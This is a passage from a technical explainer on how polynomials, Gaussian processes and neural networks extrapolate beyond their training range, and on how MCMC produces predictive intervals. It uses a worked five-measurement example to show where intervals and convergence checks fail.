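For the middle measurement this is $(10 \cdot 9 \cdot 7 \cdot 6)/(2 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) \cdot (-2)) = 945$. The full sum is

$$\hat f(10) = 126\,y_0 - 560\,y_1 + 945\,y_2 - 720\,y_3 + 210\,y_4 .$$

With the values in the table of measurements, this gives exactly 20, because the true quadratic is a special case of a degree-4 polynomial. But if the middle measurement had been 2.5 instead of 2.4, the answer would have been 114.5.

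The stated measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, ten times that change. If the five errors are independent, the standard deviation of the prediction is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 1,336. A quadratic and a cubic fitted by least squares also predict 20, with standard deviations of 17 and 129. Each extra degree of freedom increases the prediction's standard deviation only a little inside the data, but by a large factor at $x = 10$.

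A user can compute this amplification in advance. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, define the transfer coefficient as the mean squared error in the extrapolation region divided by the mean squared error in the training region. They bound it for surrogates that are weighted sums of fixed features $\phi(x)$, such as the powers of $x$. Let $B$ be the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the training region and $A$ the same average over the extrapolation region. If the surrogate's error is also a weighted sum of those features, the transfer coefficient cannot exceed the largest $\lambda$ that solves

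$$A v = \lambda B v .$$

The calculation needs no outputs from either region, only the locations of the inputs.

For a training range from 0 to 4 and a single query at $x = 10$, the square root of this bound is 7 for a straight line, 53 for a quadratic, 411 for a cubic and 3,208 for a degree-4 polynomial. So a quartic with a typical error of 0.01 inside the range could be off by 32 at $x = 10$. The bound is guaranteed only if the true function is a polynomial of no higher degree than the fitted one. Otherwise the error includes a part that the features cannot represent, and the bound may fail.

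Wei and colleagues tested this on five physical systems by moving the training region step by step away from the prediction region. Both the bound and the measured transfer coefficient grew as a power of the distance. They found the same pattern for random Fourier features, a fixed set of cosine waves with random frequencies, but there the growth has a ceiling that does not depend on distance.

### Gaussian processes return to their prior

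A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user specifies a mean function, often zero, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the function's value before any data come in, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between two outputs fades with distance.

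Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ the kernel values between the new input $x_*$ and each training input, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the measurement error. With a zero prior mean, the function's value at $x_*$ then has a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

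The nearest of the five measurements to $x = 10$ is 6 units away. With $\ell = 2$, $s = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the correlation between the function values at those two points is $\exp(-36/8) = 0.011$, and the correlations for the other measurements are 0.002 or less. Because $k_*$ is so close to zero, the data have almost no effect on either formula, and the prediction is close to the prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 5. The exact results are a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 5.0.

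The mean starts to fall before $x = 10$. It drops from 5.3 at $x = 4$ to 3.9 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 9.6.

The standard deviation is more useful because it rises from 0.9 at $x = 4$ to 5.0 at $x = 10$, showing that the query is far from the data. But the true value lies four standard deviations above the mean, so anyone who took the distribution literally would consider it almost impossible. If we change only the prior, setting $s = 20$, the same data give a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 20 at $x = 10$, and the true value is within one standard deviation of the mean.

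The formula for $v$ does not contain $y$, so for a fixed kernel the variance would be the same if the five measurements had been flat or had jumped up and down. The variance depends on the distance from the data relative to the length scale $\ell$. With $\ell = 10$, the correlation between $x = 10$ and $x = 4$ would be 0.84, and the variance at $x = 10$ would lose most of its value as a warning. Users often estimate $s$ and $\ell$ from the data, which gives the outputs some influence on the variance, but those estimates still describe how the function varies inside the training range.

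Wei and colleagues also found in their experiments that the variance followed the shape of the extrapolation error but underestimated its size, so they could not use it as an upper bound.

A user who expects a trend can put it in the prior mean, and the prediction will then return to the trend instead of to zero. A tree can provide the same warning if it has a Gaussian process in each leaf, as described in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026). Such a tree uses the leaf average for inputs near the leaf's own examples and shifts smoothly to the Gaussian process for inputs further away. Far from all data, its prediction also returns to the prior mean.

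### ReLU networks become straight lines

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it, the activation. A very common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With one input and one layer of units, the network computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, w_j x + b_j) .$$

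Each unit adds one bend to the function, at $x = -b_j / w_j$. Beyond the last bend, the function is a straight line.

Infinitely many such networks fit the five points exactly. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, studies those with the smallest weights, allowing each network an extra linear term. They can differ between some of the data points, but past the second-to-last point they all follow the line through the last two. For our data that line has slope 1.7 and reaches 15.8 at $x = 10$. Hanin leaves open whether ordinary training finds these networks.

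Better data would not help much. Even a network that had learned the true curve perfectly up to $x = 4$ and then continued in a straight line would have slope 1.8 and predict 16.4.

Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for networks with any number of inputs. They assume an infinitely wide two-layer network (one layer of ReLU units and an output layer) that starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent on the squared error in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, so the learned function can be analyzed mathematically.

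Their first theorem concerns what happens along a ray from the origin. Let $v$ be any direction and let the input be $tv$. As $t$ grows, the change in the output over a further step of length $h$ approaches a constant multiple of the step:

$$f\big((t + h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v\, h .$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the network's actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks at the rate $O(1/t)$, so it is about ten times smaller at ten times the distance.

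The output becomes linear as $t$ grows because the units stop switching on and off. A unit with weights $w$ and offset $b$ is on when $t\,(w^\top v) + b$ is positive. For large $t$, the first term determines the sign except in units where $|w^\top v|$ is less than $|b|/t$, and the share of such units falls in proportion to $1/t$.

Real networks have finite width and train in finite steps, so Xu and colleagues also tested the result experimentally. They trained networks in more than 2,000 combinations of task, training range and settings, and picked 5,000 random directions for each. Along every direction, they fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions, from the edge of the training range outwards to a distance of ten times its size. The predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as they left the training range. The main text reports $R^2$ above 0.99 in every case, while the appendix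 gives the more careful figure of over 96% of cases.

A high $R^2$ here means that the predictions lie close to a straight line, which may not match the true function. The networks extrapolated badly on quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated well on the sum of absolute values $\sum_i |x_i|$, which is linear along every ray from the origin, only with suitable settings.

The second theorem gives a condition under which the network learns a linear target $g(x) = \beta^\top x$ correctly. Suppose the training distribution covers a connected region that every ray from the origin meets, such as a box around the origin. Then, under the same assumptions about the network, the learned function converges to $\beta^\top x$ everywhere as the number of examples grows. For $d$ inputs, even $2d$ examples suffice if there is one on each side of the origin along each of $d$ perpendicular axes.

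Training data can easily fail to meet this condition. Linear regression can recover a line from data on one side of the origin because it fits only lines. A ReLU network can bend, so examples with only positive inputs do not determine its slope in the other directions. When Xu and colleagues fixed one input at a constant value, or allowed only positive or only negative values for some inputs, extrapolation errors grew much larger, even though the target was still linear. Many engineering inputs, such as a thickness or a temperature in kelvin, are always positive unless the user shifts them before training.

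Wu and colleagues extend the linear extrapolation result to ReLU networks of any depth, again in the infinite-width limit.

### Other activation functions

The shape of the activation far from zero carries over to the network, though not always in the obvious way. The sigmoid and tanh functions both level off at each end, and so do networks built from them. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that for a network with one input trained on an interval ending at $b$,

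$$|f(x) - f_\infty| \le C e^{-\kappa (x - b)}$$

for some constants $f_\infty$, $C$ and $\kappa$ as $x$ goes to infinity. The network approaches a fixed value exponentially fast.

The value at which a sigmoid network levels off can be far from the last training output. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a sigmoid network on $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3, where the target is 9 at both ends. Outside that range, the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

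Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of 15 trained networks using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, grew without limit at both ends, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and goes to zero on the other. Some units have positive input weights and some negative, and each group determines the network's growth on its own side. One of these networks returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the target is 40,000.

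*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations in networks that predict how soil slowly sinks under a load. The networks had identical layers and all fitted the first two years to within 2 to 3 mm, so there was no reason to prefer any of them based on that fit. All three failed over ten years, with the ReLU network continuing in a straight line and the tanh and sigmoid networks levelling off.

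Networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, are an important exception. Kang and colleagues found that these networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend towards a constant, close to the single value that would give the lowest average error on the training data. Rocha and colleagues, who discuss this work, attribute the difference to normalisation layers and bounded outputs, which keep the predictions from growing without limit. A surrogate with a few inputs and an unrestricted numerical output usually has neither. A constant prediction may be the more dangerous failure, since a mid-range value attracts less suspicion than one that is obviously too large.

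### Matching the model to the target

Each of these methods extrapolates well if its built-in assumption is true. But it can be nearly impossible to tell which assumption is right by testing them on data from inside the training range.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put a number on the difficulty. Suppose one of two candidate functions is the true one, and over the training inputs they differ by $\varepsilon$ in root-mean-square terms. With $n$ measurements whose errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, no test can guarantee a probability of choosing correctly higher than

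$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Cross-validation and held-out error are tests of this kind.

In our example, the best straight line through the five points is $1.4x - 0.2$. It differs from the true quadratic by only 0.17 over the five inputs, but at $x = 10$ it predicts 13.8, while the quadratic gives 20. The formula gives a 57% chance of choosing correctly between the two, barely better than tossing a coin. Reaching 95% would take about 390 measurements spread over the same five inputs. A single measurement at $x = 6$ would give 76%, and one at $x = 10$ would give 99.9%. If the user can make even one run outside the range, it is far more useful than another run inside it.

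Otherwise, the right form has to come from knowledge of the problem. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. With $x$ as its input, the network had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside. With $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, the error was 0.3% in both regions, because these two features place every $x$ on a circle that the training data already cover. The user has to know beforehand that the process is periodic. If it is not, using sines and cosines as inputs would produce meaningless predictions with the same apparent certainty.

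Even with suitable features, a model can fail to extrapolate. Another experiment trained models to predict $x^2$ on inputs between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns $x^2$ into a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83%, because nothing made it continue the line. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, had an error of 85%. Its predictions stayed within the range of its training outputs, much as a tree's do.

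The same experiment also included an exponential, $4^{x-1}$, which equals $x^2$ at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ and stays close to it in between. At $x = 10$, $x^2$ is 100 and $4^{x-1}$ is 262,144. Linear regression in the form suited to the exponential had an error of 12.8% on the exponential and more than 9,999% on $x^2$.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish two requirements for exact extrapolation. The model must be able to represent the true function, and the data must determine which of the functions the model can represent is the true one. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ over an interval that includes zero meets both requirements and extrapolates almost perfectly. The same network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but examples of the first three teeth would not determine the other forty-seven. A quadratic fitted to our five measurements has the right form, so it meets the first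 requirement, but it largely fails the second. With measurement errors of 1, its prediction has a standard deviation of 17.

One way to meet the first requirement is to change the network's architecture. Wu and colleagues study polynomial networks, which multiply the outputs of their layers together. Beyond the training data, their predictions follow a polynomial of at most the network's degree instead of a straight line. In theory, a degree-2 network can recover a target of the form $x^\top \beta x$ exactly from suitably placed examples on both sides of the origin.

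Another way is to leave the network only the linear part of the problem to learn. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the velocities of stars moving under gravity. Networks given the stars' masses, positions and velocities did not extrapolate well to new masses or distances. Extrapolation improved when the researchers added an input for each pair of stars, equal to the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of their distance. These inputs contained no new information, but a star's acceleration is a sum of such terms.

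Wei and colleagues trained surrogates on one side of a phase transition, such as the temperature at which a material becomes magnetic, and tested them on the other. Polynomials, random Fourier features and Gaussian processes recovered the new behaviour in all five systems, and the neural networks did not. In the magnetic example, the free energy is a fourth-degree polynomial in the magnetisation, so a polynomial surrogate has exactly the right form. For the other four systems, the researchers assumed that a low-degree polynomial would be close enough, and they acknowledge that they had no prior justification for this. The ranking also depends on how error is measured. For a fluid heated from below, an ordinary neural network had the lowest raw error of any method, although it missed the change in structure.

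### Assumptions from recent statistical theory

Some statisticians look for assumptions that are weaker than a full formula but still allow extrapolation. A common case is predicting the effect of changing several inputs together from an experiment that varied them one at a time. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies this problem, using training data that lie only along the coordinate axes to make predictions for the whole box the data span.

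Experiments that vary one input at a time, with the other at zero, cannot alone show how the inputs combine. The functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$ give identical results in such experiments, but at $x_1 = x_2 = 10$ they give 20 and 120. The study assumes that the output comes from functions of weighted sums of the inputs, with random noise inside those functions. The noise then affects the whole distribution of outputs along each axis, and that distribution contains information about how the inputs combine.

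Noise added to the input also helps extrapolation when there is a single input. Engelke and colleagues describe engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen that replaces the usual model $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$ with $Y = f(X + \varepsilon)$. If the largest training input is 4 and its noise is $+1$, the observed output is $f(5)$. The spread of outputs near the edge of the data therefore contains information about the function just beyond it. Shen and Meinshausen prove that this can identify the function outside the training range when there is one input. A deterministic simulator, though, has no noise to exploit, and if the noise comes from the measuring instrument, the extrapolation would rest on noise that carries no information about the function.

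Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large observations, offers another route. Buriticá and Engelke transform the input and the output so that each follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. In many cases the median of the transformed output is then nearly linear in the transformed input when the input is large,

$$\text{median}(Y^* \mid X^* = x) \approx a x + b x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1 .$$

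They fit this relation to the largest observations and extend it beyond them. They can control the relative error up to a limit that depends on the number of observations. The approach suits quantities such as river flows, where the inputs are random draws from nature and a record value comes from the same distribution as the rest. In a designed simulation study, the engineer chooses the inputs, so a range that stops at 500 nanometres has no natural tail to extrapolate from.

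## How MCMC produces distributions over parameters and predictions

The quadratic's standard deviation of 17 at $x = 10$ comes from a formula for weighted sums of fixed features, and most simulators don't have that form. Bayesian inference with MCMC can produce a spread for them too, because it only needs to run the model at one set of parameter values after another.

### The integral that MCMC avoids

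Bayes' rule divides the prior times the likelihood by the probability of the data. If $D$ stands for the data and $\theta$ for the unknown parameters, that probability is

$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Computing the product inside the integral for a single value of $\theta$ takes only one run of the model. The integral, often called the evidence, is the average of the likelihood over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

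For a nonlinear model, this integral usually has no exact solution. Alawieh, Goodman and Bell (2019), in *Iterative Construction of Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Bayesian Inference*, write that approximating it on a grid takes too much computation when a slow model has more than two or three parameters. With more parameters, a grid becomes impractical even for a fast model. Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, calculates that ten parameters with 100 grid points each require $10^{20}$ evaluations. At a billion evaluations per second, that would take about 3,000 years.

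Random guessing fails for a similar reason. If the data narrow each of the ten parameters to a tenth of its prior range, only about one guess in ten billion falls in the region consistent with the data.

MCMC needs only the ratio of the posterior at two parameter values, $\theta'$ and $\theta$:

$$\frac{p(\theta' \mid D)}{p(\theta \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')}{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)} .$$

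The evidence is the same number for both values, so it cancels.

### The Metropolis algorithm

Metropolis and colleagues used the first MCMC method in 1953 to simulate a system of idealised molecules (*MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, 2012). Arianna Rosenbluth did much of the programming. The algorithm builds a chain of parameter values as follows.

1. Choose a starting value $\theta$.
2. Propose a new value $\theta'$ by adding a random step to $\theta$. The step and its reverse must be equally likely, as they are for a normal distribution centred on zero.
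3. Compute the ratio $r$ of the posterior at $\theta'$ to the posterior at $\theta$.
4. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. If $u \le r$, move to $\theta'$. Otherwise stay at $\theta$.
5. Record the current value, even if it has not changed, and return to step 2.

If the proposed value is more probable than the current one, $r$ is above 1 and the chain always moves. If it is less probable, the chain moves with probability $r$.

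We can try this on the five measurements with a straight line, written as

$$y = a + b\,(x - 2),$$

where $a$ is the height of the line in the middle of the data and $b$ is its slope. We give both parameters flat priors, which means that no value is favoured over any other before the data come in. The priors then cancel as well. Since each measurement error has standard deviation 1, the ratio depends only on $S$, the sum of the squared differences between the line and the measurements:

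$$r = \exp\!\left(\frac{S_{\text{current}} - S_{\text{proposed}}}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the chain is at $a = 2$, $b = 1$. This line predicts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its $S$ is 3.54. The random step leads to $a = 2.3$, $b = 1.2$, where $S$ is 0.99. The ratio is $\exp(1.275) = 3.6$, so the chain moves.

The next proposal is $a = 2.9$, $b = 0.9$, where $S$ is 3.09, so the ratio is $\exp(-1.05) = 0.35$. If $u = 0.62$, the algorithm rejects the proposal and records $a = 2.3$, $b = 1.2$ a second time. If $u = 0.2$, it accepts the proposal, even though the new line is worse than the current one. Because of these occasional moves to less probable values, the samples reflect the width of the posterior, whereas an algorithm that moved only to better lines would end at the best one and stay there.

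The user has to choose the size of the random steps. With tiny steps, the algorithm accepts nearly all proposals, but the chain takes very long to explore the parameter space. If the steps are huge, most proposals have implausible parameter values and are rejected, so the chain rarely moves. Ting's rule of thumb is to aim for an acceptance rate of 20 to 40%.

Correlated parameters cause a related problem. If we had described the line by its height at $x = 0$ instead of $x = 2$, the height and slope would have had a posterior correlation of $-0.82$, because a line that starts higher can fit about as well if it rises less steeply. The plausible values would form a narrow diagonal ridge, and equal-sized steps in all directions would mostly land outside it. Measuring $x$ from the centre of the data removes the correlation. Simulators often have no such simple fix, but the user can estimate the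 correlations from a short pilot run and stretch the proposed steps to match.

### Why the samples follow the posterior

In a large set of chains that already follow the posterior, there are 35 chains near the line with $a = 2.9$ and $b = 0.9$ for every 100 near the line with $a = 2.3$ and $b = 1.2$, because the first line is 0.35 times as probable as the second. A chain near either line is equally likely to propose a move to the other, so for every 100 proposals from the more probable line to the less probable one, there are 35 in the opposite direction. The algorithm accepts 35% of the proposals to the less probable line and all of those to the more probable one. Thus 35 chains move each way, and the number near each line stays the same.

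This property is called detailed balance. Let $q$ be the probability density of proposing either move. The flow from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is

$$p(\theta \mid D)\; q\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{p(\theta' \mid D)}{p(\theta \mid D)}\right) = q\, \min\big(p(\theta \mid D),\, p(\theta' \mid D)\big).$$

The right-hand side does not change if we swap $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so the flow from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ equals the flow from $\theta'$ to $\theta$. Since this holds for every pair of values, a crowd distributed according to the posterior stays distributed that way after each step.

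A variant called Metropolis–Hastings allows proposals that favour one direction. To restore the balance, it multiplies $r$ by the probability density of proposing the reverse step divided by the density of proposing the step itself.

Detailed balance doesn't guarantee that a chain started elsewhere will reach the posterior, since a chain that never moves also satisfies it. Ting lists three further conditions. The chain must be able to get from any region to any other, it must not go round in a fixed cycle, and its expected time to return to places it has been must be finite. Rejections prevent fixed cycles because they make the timing irregular. The third condition can fail with flat priors. If we had only one measurement, infinitely many lines would pass exactly through it, and the chain would drift towards ever steeper ones. Five measurements are enough to prevent this.

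The first condition causes the most trouble in practice. If two regions of parameter values fit the data but the values between them fit very poorly, a chain with short steps may never cross from one to the other. Given infinite time, the chain would usually reach the other region, but Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that over a finite run the behaviour of these algorithms "can be almost arbitrarily bad."

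### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The Metropolis algorithm proposes steps without using the slope of the posterior, which becomes inefficient with many parameters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope to propose better steps. It treats $U(\theta) = -\log p(\theta \mid D)$ as the height of a frictionless landscape, so that the most probable values lie at the bottom of a valley. At each iteration, it gives the current point a random momentum $m$, simulates its motion for a while, and proposes the point where it ends up. Exact motion would conserve the total energy $H = U(\theta) + m^2/2$, and the algorithm would accept every proposal. In practice, a computer approximates the motion in short leapfrog steps, which introduce a small error. The algorithm corrects for this error by accepting the proposal with probability $\min(1, \exp(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}))$. Proposals can therefore be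 far from the current point and still have a good chance of acceptance.

In *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, Mukherjee and Vats (2026) sampled a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, using paths of the same total length but jumps of different lengths. The algorithm accepted 99.95% of the proposals with jumps of 0.1, about 92% with jumps of 1, and only 0.4% with a single jump of 10. Packages such as Stan and PyMC choose these settings automatically. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the derivative of the posterior with respect to each parameter, which many older simulators cannot supply. It samples the same posterior as the Metropolis algorithm, so a user who switches gets the same answer sooner.

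### What the convergence checks can miss

The first samples of a chain, called the burn-in, depend on where the chain started, so users discard them. They usually find the end of the burn-in by plotting each parameter against the step number and looking for the point where it stops drifting. However, a chain that has settled into one of two plausible regions also stops drifting, and its plot looks just like that of a chain that has explored both. The Geweke test, which compares the average of an early stretch of the chain with that of a late stretch, misses this problem too.

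The samples that remain are not independent, because each is a short step from the last. The effective sample size (ESS) estimates how many independent samples would pin down the average of a parameter equally well. For $N$ samples whose correlation at a separation of $k$ steps is $\rho_k$,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho_k} .$$

The denominator is called the autocorrelation time. If it equals 20, then 10,000 samples estimate an average as precisely as 500 independent ones. For the five measurements, the posterior of the slope has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a chain of this length would estimate the mean slope to within about $0.32/\sqrt{500} = 0.014$. Hogg and Foreman-Mackey (2017), in *Data analysis recipes*, consider the autocorrelation time the most important test of convergence because it translates directly into an error on the result.

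Estimates can be poor even when the ESS is large. A single chain that moves freely within one region will have a high ESS even if it has missed another region. The usual ESS also measures only how precisely the chain estimates the mean, whereas a 95% interval depends on the tails of the distribution, which chains often explore less efficiently. Vehtari and colleagues propose a separate "tail ESS", based on the 5% and 95% quantiles.

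The most widely used check runs several chains from scattered starting points and asks whether they agree. Let $W$ be the average variance within the chains, and let $V$ be the variance of the chains' averages. With $N$ samples per chain,

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}\, W + V}{W}} .$$

If the chains agree, $V$ is close to zero and $\hat R$ is close to 1. Suppose four long chains each have a variance of 1, and three have an average of 0 while the fourth has an average of 1. Then $V = 0.25$ and $\hat R = 1.12$. If the fourth chain's average is only 0.5, $\hat R$ falls to 1.03. For years the customary limit was 1.1, so the second case would have passed. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a limit of 1.01, with at least four chains and a total ESS above 400.

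They also found failures that no limit on $\hat R$ would fix. In one test they simulated four chains of 1,000 samples and shrank the variance of one chain to a third of the others', so that it would badly underestimate the extremes. The traditional $\hat R$ still stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions, because it detects differences between the chains' averages, and these agreed. In another test the distribution had such heavy tails that its variance was infinite, and $\hat R$ did not detect that one chain was centred on a different value from the others. Their improved version replaces the samples by their ranks, and then repeats the calculation on each sample's distance from the median. It detected both problems, though they concede that it "can be defeated too". Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, still call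 the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

If all the chains start near one region and none reaches the other, all of these checks will pass, so the starting points should be far apart.

Long chains also take a lot of computation. Chu (2024) says in *Physics Based & Machine Learning Methods For Uncertainty Estimation In Turbulence Modeling* that a chain usually needs a hundred thousand to a million samples. Each proposal requires a run of the model, and the runs within a chain must happen one after another because each proposal depends on the outcome of the last. Many analysts therefore run the chain on a surrogate instead.

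### From parameters to predictions

Once the chain has produced samples of the parameters, prediction takes little extra work. For each sample, the analyst runs the model at the new input and adds a random measurement error. The results are samples from the predictive distribution. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) illustrates this with a three-parameter model of global temperature, in which the program used for fitting also generates predictions from the posterior samples.

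For the straight line, the sample $a = 2.3$, $b = 1.2$ gives $2.3 + 1.2 \times 8 = 11.9$ at $x = 10$. If the random error is 0.7, the simulated measurement is 12.6. A sample with $a = 2.8$ and $b = 1.6$ gives 15.6 before the error is added. Once there are a few thousand simulated measurements, the range that leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of them is a 95% predictive interval. If the model is slow, the analyst can run it on every twentieth sample, for example, and lose little information when neighbouring samples are nearly identical.

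The spread of these results has two sources. One is the measurement error, which would remain even if we knew the line exactly. The other is our uncertainty about the line. The variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(y_{\text{new}}) = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{measurement noise}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\theta \mid D}\big[f(x_{\text{new}}, \theta)\big]}_{\text{parameter uncertainty}},$$

where $f$ is the model's output without noise. More data reduce the second term but not the first.

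To estimate where the true curve lies, rather than what an instrument would read, one should leave out the first term. Adding noise to a single best-fit line ignores the second term. For the five measurements, this shortcut would give an interval of $13.8 \pm 2.0$ at $x = 10$, which is far too narrow even if the true relationship is a straight line.

### The straight line at $x = 10$ and $x = 20$

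The straight line is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can see what MCMC would converge to. With flat priors, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the least-squares fit. The height $a$ has a mean of 2.6 and a variance of $1/5$, because it is essentially the average of five measurements. The slope $b$ has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of $1/\sum (x_i - 2)^2 = 1/10$, which makes its standard deviation 0.32. The two are independent, so the predictive variance is

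$$\text{Var}(y_{\text{new}}) = 1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{(x - 2)^2}{10} .$$

The 1 is the measurement noise. The $1/5$ comes from the uncertain height and is the same everywhere. The last term comes from the uncertain slope and grows with distance from the centre of the data, because an error in the slope shifts the prediction more further out.

At $x = 4$, the variance is 1.6. At $x = 10$, it is 7.6, and nearly all of it comes from parameter uncertainty. The standard deviation there is 2.76, so the 95% interval is $13.8 \pm 5.4$. At $x = 20$, the interval is $27.8 \pm 11.4$.

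The interval therefore widens outside the training range, as it should, but not enough to include the true values. Its upper end is 19.2 at $x = 10$, where the true value is 20, and 39.2 at $x = 20$, where the true value is 60.

Bad luck does not explain this result. If the whole experiment were repeated many times with new random errors of the stated size, the 95% interval at $x = 10$ would contain a new measurement only 39% of the time. The interval at $x = 20$ would contain one about once in 6,000 repetitions.

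The failure gets worse with distance because the line's error grows faster than the interval widens. Far from the data, the half-width of the interval grows by about 0.62 for each unit of $x$, while the error of the line, $0.1(x-2)^2 - 0.2$, grows with the square of the distance. The interval covers the true curve up to about $x = 9.2$ but not beyond.

Repeating the same measurements would make the interval worse, because the posterior would narrow around the best straight line even though the true curve is not straight. With 100 repeats of each of the five measurements and the same averages, the standard deviation of the slope would fall to 0.03 and the interval at $x = 10$ would shrink to $13.8 \pm 2.0$.

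### The quadratic

Now we let the curve bend by adding a third parameter $c$, which multiplies $x^2$ and also has a flat prior. The posterior of $c$ has a mean of 0.1, which is the true value, but its standard deviation is 0.27, so we can't tell from the measurements whether the curve bends up or down.

| $x$ | True value | Straight line, 95% interval | Quadratic, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
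| 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 ± 2.1 | 2.4 ± 2.4 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.4 ± 2.5 | 5.6 ± 2.7 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 8.2 ± 3.3 | 9.6 ± 8.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.8 ± 5.4 | 20 ± 33 |
| 20 | 60 | 27.8 ± 11.4 | 60 ± 169 |

At $x = 10$, the quadratic's interval runs from $-13$ to 53. It contains the true value, and under repeated experiments it would contain a new measurement exactly 95% of the time. But it is nearly useless, since anyone who had seen the five measurements might have guessed a similar range without a calculation. The central value of 20 matches the true value exactly only because the five measurements happen to contain no error, which the analyst cannot know.

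Inside the training range, the two models give almost the same predictions and intervals. The sixfold difference at $x = 10$ comes from the analyst's choice between a straight line and a quadratic, made before the chain started. A straight line is equivalent to a quadratic whose prior puts all its probability on $c = 0$. No data can change that value, so the line's posterior contains no uncertainty about curvature.

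Between these extremes, the analyst could give $c$ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, if a physical argument makes it unlikely that $c$ is much larger than 0.1 in either direction. The interval at $x = 10$ is then $14.6 \pm 12.6$, which contains the true value and is much narrower than the quadratic model's interval. But the data reduce the standard deviation of $c$ only from 0.100 to 0.094, so the interval mostly reflects the physical argument and will be wrong if that argument is wrong.

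The predictive spread is thus conditional on the form of the model. MCMC works out the consequences of choosing a straight line or a quadratic, but none of its five steps tests that choice. A chain for the straight line would easily pass every convergence check, because its posterior has a single peak and no awkward correlations. One response is to add a term for model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model at its best parameter values, but that term also needs a prior outside the data. Two other common responses are to check the model against the data and to average over several models.

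### Posterior predictive checks

Data inside the training range may reveal that a model has the wrong form. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model and checks whether the real one would look out of place among them. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) traces the idea to work by Box, Rubin, and Gelman and colleagues between 1980 and 1996.

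The comparison requires a number that summarizes some feature of a data set. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) calls this number the diagnostic function. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets for which the number is at least as large as it is for the real data set. A p-value very close to 0 or 1 is a sign that the model fits the data poorly.

The natural feature to check in the five measurements is their bend. We repeatedly draw a line from the posterior, simulate five measurements from it, fit a quadratic to them and record its $c$. These values average zero because the lines are straight, and the noise gives them a standard deviation of 0.27. The real data have $c = 0.1$. About 35% of the simulated data sets have a $c$ at least this large, so the check gives no reason to doubt the straight line.

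Checking the overall fit does not reveal the problem either. The squared distances between the real measurements and the best line add up to 0.14, and about 99% of the artificial data sets have a larger total. An analyst might conclude from this suspiciously close fit that the measurement errors are smaller than stated, which is true here, but would be unlikely to conclude that the line is the wrong shape.

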